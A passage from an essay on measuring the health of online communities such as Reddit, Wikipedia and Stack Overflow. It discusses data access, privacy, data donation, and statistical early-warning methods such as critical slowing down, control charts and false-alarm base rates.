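A change in sampling has the same effect as deletion. If a new limit allows the researcher to collect only a random half of the comments, measured reciprocity drops immediately from 0.40 to 0.20. Sampling whole threads is better because most people who reply to each other do so in the same thread. Meta's tool makes this difficult. Bekavac and Palmieri calculate that collecting the comments on a handful of viral posts would use up its weekly limit of 1,000 queries.

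When a platform revises its terms or definitions, the researcher should compute the indicator both the old and new ways for the same few months. If reciprocity is 0.40 under the old method and 0.32 under the new one, later readers will know that the change in method caused the drop. This requires advance notice from the platform, and people who relied on Reddit's open addresses had only days of notice.

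### Privacy and consent

A full copy of a forum, kept for 10 years, would solve most of these problems, but it would contain posts that members have since deleted, such as one about an illness or an abusive partner. Even people who leave their posts up may not expect a university to store them. In *The Stakes of “Publicly Accessible”* (Verfassungsblog, 2025), Daphne Keller cites an early finding that 48 per cent of Twitter users had fewer than 10 followers. Many of them presumably expected almost nobody to read their tweets.

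Keller thinks the law should count such posts as publicly accessible and protect their authors by limiting what each project may do with them. For example, a study of healthcare fraud could collect posts from a Facebook group for cancer patients but discard identifying details and irrelevant posts. This seems better than excluding whole categories of posts, because researchers often can't tell in advance how many people have seen something. But it relies on researchers to follow their own rules once they have the data.

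Asking every member of a large forum for consent is impractical. Letting people opt out is easier, but the operators of fake accounts would be the first to do so. Similarly, Keller wants researchers to take account of users' wish to delete their posts, but she would not remove all deleted posts from research, partly because that would also hide what platforms had taken down. The detailed rules for vetted access help a little by stopping platforms from imposing their own deletion requirements on researchers unless the regulator has included them in the request.

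A researcher could save only monthly totals instead of anyone's posts, such as the number of reply links from one member to another and how many were reciprocated. These totals reveal almost nothing about individuals, but nobody can recompute them later. If someone discovers in 2030 that 500 members of the forum were AI accounts, nobody will be able to remove those accounts from the 2026 figures for human members. Keeping the reply network with codes in place of usernames would allow the correction, but it is less private because someone who remembers a few exchanges might work out which code belongs to whom. The totals are probably the better choice for a health forum, while a programming forum could reasonably keep the coded network under restricted access.

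### Data from members and moderators

Data donation doesn't require the platform's permission, and users consent by donating. EU law entitles people to a copy of the data a company holds about them, and they can pass it on to a researcher. A Reddit user's copy includes the votes they cast, so donations could show whether people in one camp ever upvote a correction from the other.

Donations work less well for measuring exchanges in a private group. If 20 per cent of members donate their comments, and donors are no more likely than others to talk to each other, the researcher will have both sides of only 4 per cent of the exchanges. Donors are also likely to be more trusting and more interested in research than other members. And a donated file may contain messages from members who haven't consented.

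In a panel, the same people let software record what they see online, year after year. This gives researchers exposure data without the platform's help, but most panels are too small to study a single community. A random panel of 5,000 EU Reddit users would include about nine members of a subreddit with 100,000 EU users. A panel recruited from one large forum would be more useful, if researchers keep replacing people who leave.

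Communities can also measure themselves. A subreddit's moderators could run a program that counts replies, mutual pairs and unanswered comments every day, before most deletions happen. They can see the posts they have removed, so they can check whether a rise in reciprocity comes only from those removals. The Wikipedia observatory that Aragón and Sáez-Trumper planned would have given volunteers a similar tool.

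On the Croatian Wikipedia, though, the administrators would have controlled the figures. Outsiders can limit this risk by choosing a month at random and recomputing its totals while the posts are still up. Several communities could share the same published program, so that their figures remain comparable if one group of volunteers quits. The program would still need Reddit's permission to read the site, so the moderators should store the totals outside Reddit.

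## Can any indicator warn before the damage is done?

Moderators who have stored daily totals for several years can look back after something goes wrong and see which figures had already changed. A *leading* indicator changes before the damage, a *coincident* indicator changes along with it, and a *lagging* indicator changes later. To work as an early warning, an indicator has to change reliably before the damage and early enough for someone to act.

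Some indicators lag by definition. A count of the decisions that members reverse within 90 days isn't complete until 90 days after the last decision. An outside list of uncorrected errors describes damage that has already happened. These measures are better for checking whether another indicator gives early warning than for giving one themselves.

Anyone who searches through enough figures after a disaster will find something unusual that came before it. For example, the Croatian Wikipedia had practically only one active bureaucrat for a time before its capture, so a count of active bureaucrats might have given years of warning. But other small editions have probably had a single bureaucrat and come to no harm.

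To show that an indicator gives early warning, a researcher would have to choose it and its alarm level in advance, then follow communities that stay healthy as well as ones that get worse. Outsiders would also have to audit the communities' accuracy often. If they check only in December and find that accuracy has fallen, they can't tell whether an alarm in June came before or after the damage.

No one seems to have run such a test for epistemic health. The nearest equivalent on Reddit is *Are Proactive Interventions for Reddit Communities Feasible?* (Habib, Bin Musa and colleagues, 2021). It compared 264 subreddits that Reddit had banned or hidden from search with similar ones it had left alone, and reports that software could identify the future offenders early. But the software was predicting Reddit's action against problems such as hate and incitement to violence, which is different from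 predicting whether members get their facts right.

### Slow recovery from shocks

The most ambitious idea comes from research on lakes, fisheries and the climate. Some of these systems have a *tipping point*, a threshold at which a small change in conditions causes an abrupt shift that is hard to undo. Near certain kinds of tipping point, a system takes longer to recover from disturbances, which researchers call *critical slowing down*. In principle, an observer could detect this slowing without knowing what is going wrong.

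Take the share of requests for a source that nobody answers in a forum. Let $x_t$ be the difference between that share in week $t$ and its usual level. A simple model is

$$x_{t+1} = \phi\, x_t + \epsilon_t$$

where $\phi$ is the part of a disturbance that remains after a week and $\epsilon_t$ is new random noise with variance $\sigma^2$. If a bad week raises the share by 10 points and $\phi$ is 0.5, less than one point of the rise remains after four weeks. If $\phi$ is 0.9, 6.6 points remain.

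Slow recovery also makes the fluctuations larger, because new disturbances arrive before the old ones have faded. The noise is independent of $x_t$, so the variances of the two terms add up. If the forum's fluctuations are stable, their variance $V$ is the same every week, which gives

$$V = \phi^2 V + \sigma^2, \qquad V = \frac{\sigma^2}{1-\phi^2}$$

As $\phi$ rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the variance grows from $1.33\,\sigma^2$ to $5.26\,\sigma^2$, about fourfold. The correlation between one week and the next, called the *autocorrelation*, equals $\phi$, so it rises too.

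A standard equation for a tipping point shows why $\phi$ should approach 1:

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = c - x^2$$

Here $x$ is the state of the system, and $c$ stands for outside conditions that are slowly getting worse. The system rests at $x = \sqrt{c}$, and small disturbances fade at the rate $2\sqrt{c}$. As $c$ falls towards zero, so does the speed of recovery. Once $c$ is negative, there is no resting point and $x$ collapses.

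In a forum, variance can also grow because there are fewer posts. If the number of requests for a source falls from 600 a week to 150, the part of the variance due to chance quadruples, about the same increase as when $\phi$ rises from 0.5 to 0.9. A forum losing members to chatbots could therefore appear to approach a tipping point when it is only shrinking. A researcher can avoid this by computing the share from the same number of randomly chosen requests each week, and by checking whether the autocorrelation has also risen.

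### Hashtags, lakes and simulations

Kuehn, Martens and Romero (2018), in *Critical Transitions in Social Network Activity*, looked for these signs in about 477 million tweets from June to December 2009. They calculated how often people used certain hashtags each hour, then measured the variance and autocorrelation over sliding 50-hour windows. Both rose before the peaks of #halloween, #thanksgiving and #xmas. Neither gave warning of the peak in #michaeljackson on the day the singer died, and the peaks in #flu looked unpredictable.

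This is weak support for using the method on communities. People knew the dates of the three holidays and were already using the hashtags more as the dates approached. Hourly counts usually vary more when they are higher, so the variance might have risen without any slowing down. Kuehn and colleagues acknowledge that someone who saw only the earlier data would have to consider that no peak might come. They present the result as a proof of principle and leave open whether the signs also precede unexpected events.

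Some collapses give no such sign. Boettiger, Ross and Hastings (2013), in *Early warning signals*, point out that a large outside shock can shift a system abruptly without any slowing down beforehand. ChatGPT's release was such a shock for Stack Overflow, so the site's question counts in 2022 could hardly have contained a warning. In some population models, variance falls before a collapse instead of rising. False alarms are also possible, because fluctuations can grow and last longer in a system that is changing smoothly and has no tipping point.

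Studying only systems that collapsed makes the warning signs look more reliable than they are. Boettiger and Hastings (2012), in *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy*, simulated populations whose living conditions never changed. In 266 runs, the population still died out through rare bad luck. Variance and autocorrelation were more likely to rise before these collapses than in the other runs, although no tipping point was approaching. A population that collapses by chance must first move far from its normal level, and that movement looks like slow recovery. A researcher who studied only the Croatian Wikipedia and Stack Overflow could overrate the signs for the same reason.

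Published results probably share this bias. *Tipping point detection and early warnings in climate, ecological, and human systems* (Dakos, Boulton and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 229 studies that applied warning signs to real data. About 68 per cent reported success and only 3.4 per cent reported failure. None of the failures was in the social sciences, which accounted for 12 per cent of the studies. Dakos and colleagues advise caution because most of the studies looked back at known tipping points and journals prefer positive results.

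A tougher test gave much poorer results. O'Brien, Deb and colleagues (2023), in *Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data*, examined plankton records from nine lakes, including stable periods. They classified only four of the 18 combinations of lake and plankton type as having passed a tipping point. Most warning signs did no better than chance. The best group of methods, which combined several species, was right 59 per cent of the time on monthly data, with a margin of error that included 50 per cent. One machine-learning model detected 92 per cent of the tipping points in monthly data but correctly classified only 20 per cent of the other records as having none. A version trained on rescaled data detected 12 per cent of the tipping points and classified 77 per cent of the other records correctly.

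Masuda (2026), in *Detecting and forecasting tipping points from sample variance alone*, tries to distinguish an approaching tipping point from an ordinary rise in variance. Near the tipping points he considers, variance should follow a curve that shoots upwards,

$$V(u) = a\,(u_c - u)^{-\gamma} + b$$

where $u$ is the condition that is changing and $u_c$ is its value at the tipping point. His method raises an alarm if this curve fits clearly better than a straight line three times in a row. It detected 93 to 100 per cent of the tipping points in various simulations, and gave no false alarms in 100 runs each of two models without one. It was much worse at locating the tipping point.

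Masuda did not apply the method to real data, and it needs more data than a forum could easily provide. He calculated each variance from 100 measurements, and the method needs at least 10 variances before it can raise an alarm. With one measurement a day and no overlap between periods, that takes 1,000 days. A shrinking forum could also trigger a false alarm. If the number of requests for a source falls steadily towards zero, the part of the variance that comes from chance follows exactly this curve, with $\gamma = 1$.

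Falling variance can also be a warning sign. *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series* (Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes, 2026) describes systems that recover faster as a transition approaches, so their variance and autocorrelation both fall. Without a good model of a community, nobody can tell whether a rise or a fall in these measures is the warning.

### Tipping point or steady decline?

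All of this matters only if communities have tipping points. One could plausibly arise when a few experts leave a forum. More questions then go unanswered, the remaining experts have less reason to stay, and more of them leave.

*Predictive Assistance and the Temporal Dynamics of Exploratory Compression* (2026) finds in a mathematical model that AI assistance can erode people's abilities gradually, without any threshold, if they use it instead of exploring for themselves. The model has a tipping point only under further assumptions. Ability that falls below that point keeps falling, and if people rely on AI heavily enough, no healthy level of ability can last. A model by Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026) also produces a self-reinforcing loss of shared knowledge, because people who put less effort into learning contribute less knowledge for others to use. *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*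 (2026), however, argues that this result depends on how much people reduce their effort when AI improves, which nobody has measured.

Nettasinghe and Zhao found that their model of people, AI and a shared archive can also oscillate. A community that behaved like this could recover after an alarm for reasons unrelated to anyone's response to it.

Stack Overflow's monthly question counts are consistent with a tipping point but don't prove one. The number of new questions fell by an average of 7 per cent a month between November 2022 and December 2024, 11 per cent a month over the following year, and 15 per cent a month from then until September 2026. The decline may be causing further decline, but chatbots also became much better over the same period, which alone could explain the acceleration. A community that failed to recover after the original cause had gone would be better evidence.

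*Postmortem Analysis of Decayed Online Social Communities* (2018) offers some support for the idea that when some members leave, others follow. It compared Stack Exchange sites that had died out with sites that survived, and concluded that whether a site stayed active depended mainly on its expert members. The sites that died had been less resilient from the start. The study also warned that the Statistics site might be in decline, a prediction others can check. It measured decline by activity, though, and the answers on a quiet site can still be correct.

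If experts matter most, watching a few of them may be enough. MacLaren, Kundu and Masuda (2023), in *Early Warnings for Multistage Transitions in Dynamics on Networks*, simulated networks in which some members tip before others. Watching a small group of members gave at least as good a warning as watching the whole network, but the best group to watch changed as the transition progressed. A forum that always watched the same five experts could therefore miss the later stages.

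### A baseline for each community

A simpler approach is to learn what is normal for a community and raise an alarm when an indicator moves too far from it. This works for steady decline as well as for tipping points. Factories have long used *control charts* this way, and psychologists have adapted them to monitor people.

Smit and Snippe (2023), in *Real-time monitoring of increases in restlessness to assess idiographic risk of recurrence*, studied 41 people who had recovered from depression and were coming off antidepressants. The participants rated their restlessness on a phone five times a day for four months. The first 28 days served as each person's own baseline, with a mean $m$ and a standard deviation $s$. The researchers then updated a smoothed average $z_t$ with each day's rating $y_t$:

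$$z_t = \lambda\, y_t + (1-\lambda)\, z_{t-1}, \qquad \text{limit} = m + L s\sqrt{\frac{\lambda}{2-\lambda}}$$

They set $L$ to 2.56 and $\lambda$ to 0.1, so each new day counted for a tenth of the average. The limit shown here applies once a chart has run for a while; it is slightly tighter early on.

In the forum, 40 per cent of requests for a source might normally go unanswered, with a weekly standard deviation of 4 points. The alarm limit is then 42.3 per cent. One bad week at 46 per cent raises the smoothed average by only 0.6 points and triggers no alarm. If the share stays at 46 per cent, the average passes the limit in about five weeks.

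Restlessness rose above the limit in 15 of the 22 people whose depression returned, and in 10 of them at least a month beforehand. Five of the 19 who stayed well also had false alarms, about as many as chance would produce, because these settings give a false alarm every 318 days on average and the monitoring lasted three months. The researchers first noticed the pattern in a pilot study of seven people, then published their plan before analysing the larger group. Research on online communities could follow the same steps.

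A forum is harder to monitor than a person's restlessness because what is normal for it keeps changing. Habib and colleagues found that the vocabulary of subreddits kept changing from month to month. Outside events caused large jumps, as the Christchurch mosque shootings did in r/newzealand and the 2016 American election did in r/feminism. The researchers therefore measured each subreddit's position relative to others. When r/news switched from the American primaries to COVID-19, similar subreddits did the same, so its relative position changed much less than its vocabulary. A control chart could likewise track the difference between a forum and several comparable ones.

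Constantly updating the baseline also makes a slow decline hard to detect, because the baseline shifts with it. If the unanswered share rises by 0.1 points a week, it stays within about 1.5 points of its average for the previous 28 weeks, yet it rises by about 5 points a year. The moderators should keep an old baseline, preferably from before ChatGPT, alongside the recent one.

Control charts also assume that observations are independent. *The Exponentially Weighted Moving Average Procedure for Detecting Changes*, a tutorial for psychologists, describes this type of chart as fairly robust when its assumptions fail. But if the autocorrelation $\phi$ is 0.5, the smoothed average fluctuates about 1.6 times as much as the formula predicts, and false alarms become much more frequent. It is safer to set the limit by running the chart on the forum's own past data.

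*Change-point tests* are better at finding when a change began. For every possible date, the test compares the average before it with the average after it, then picks the date with the largest difference. With so many dates, chance alone will often produce a difference of two standard errors, so the test should require about three. It also needs a good number of observations after the change, so it is more useful for comparing the date of a decline with the arrival of AI accounts than for early warning.

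### Why most alarms would be false

Even an accurate test gives mostly false alarms if few communities are in trouble. Imagine that 20 of 1,000 communities degrade in a year. A test with 80 per cent sensitivity flags 16 of them. If it also flags 5 per cent of the 980 healthy ones, that adds 49 false alarms, so only 16 of the 65 alarms are real. Moving the alarm level changes the balance:

| Alarm level | Degrading communities flagged | Healthy communities flagged | Share of alarms that are real |
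|---|---|---|---|
| Low (95% sensitivity, 20% false alarms) | 19 of 20 | 196 of 980 | 9% |
| Middle (80% sensitivity, 5% false alarms) | 16 of 20 | 49 of 980 | 25% |
| High (50% sensitivity, 1% false alarms) | 10 of 20 | 10 of 980 | 50% |

*Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions* (2012) recommends working out this trade-off from the available data before relying on any warning sign. The acceptable rate of false alarms depends on what happens after an alarm. Three false alarms for every real one may be acceptable if the response is to have specialists check 50 recent answers, but they would do a lot of harm if the response is to ban new members or lock discussions.

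Studies that include many bad cases make a test look more useful than it would be in practice. In the depression study, 15 of the 20 alarms were right, but more than half the participants relapsed. If a test with the same accuracy were applied to 1,000 communities, 20 of which degrade, it would give about 14 correct alarms and 258 false ones.

Frequent testing adds to the problem. A weekly test with a 1 per cent false alarm rate sounds strict, but if the weeks are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is

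$$1 - 0.99^{52} = 0.41$$

so 41 per cent of healthy communities would have one. To keep the yearly figure at 5 per cent, the weekly rate would have to be about 0.1 per cent, and the test would then miss more of the real declines.

### Combining indicators

Waiting until two indicators agree can reduce false alarms. In the table, each indicator has an assumed sensitivity of 80 per cent and an assumed false alarm rate of 5 per cent.

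| Rule for an alarm | Real declines flagged | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One indicator | 16 | 49 | 25% |
| Either of two, with independent errors | 19 | 96 | 17% |
| Both, with independent errors | 13 | 2 | 84% |
| Both, but they share half of their false alarms | 13 | 25 | 34% |
| Both, with identical errors | 16 | 49 | 25% |

Requiring both indicators works very well if their errors are independent. Most of the benefit disappears if they share half of their false alarms, and all of it disappears if they always make the same mistakes.

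Many of the indicators would share errors because they come from the same records, so two of them may provide little more information than one. If a platform stops supplying some of the comments, reciprocity falls and more comments appear to have no reply. A major news event can bring in newcomers who change viewpoint diversity, hostility and the time to agreement at once. Human-only versions of several indicators will also share the mistakes of whichever AI-text detector they use.

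The lake data give little reason to expect much from combining warning signs automatically. O'Brien and colleagues found that composites of several statistics from a single record were fairly good at identifying lakes that were not approaching a tipping point, but identified only about half of those that were. The statistics in each composite came from the same plankton counts, so they were bound to share some errors.

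A better second check would use different evidence. If a control chart based on reply records flags 65 communities, outside specialists could audit the accuracy of recent answers in each. If they confirmed 90 per cent of the real declines and 5 per cent of the false alarms, about 17 communities would remain flagged, 14 of them with a real problem. The specialists would examine only 65 communities instead of 1,000, but some of the damage would already have happened by then.

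They should also audit some communities that the chart did not flag, to learn how many declines it misses. In this example, four of the 935 unflagged communities are degrading. A random sample of 50 would have only about a one in five chance of including any of them, so estimating the chart's sensitivity would take many years of such checks.
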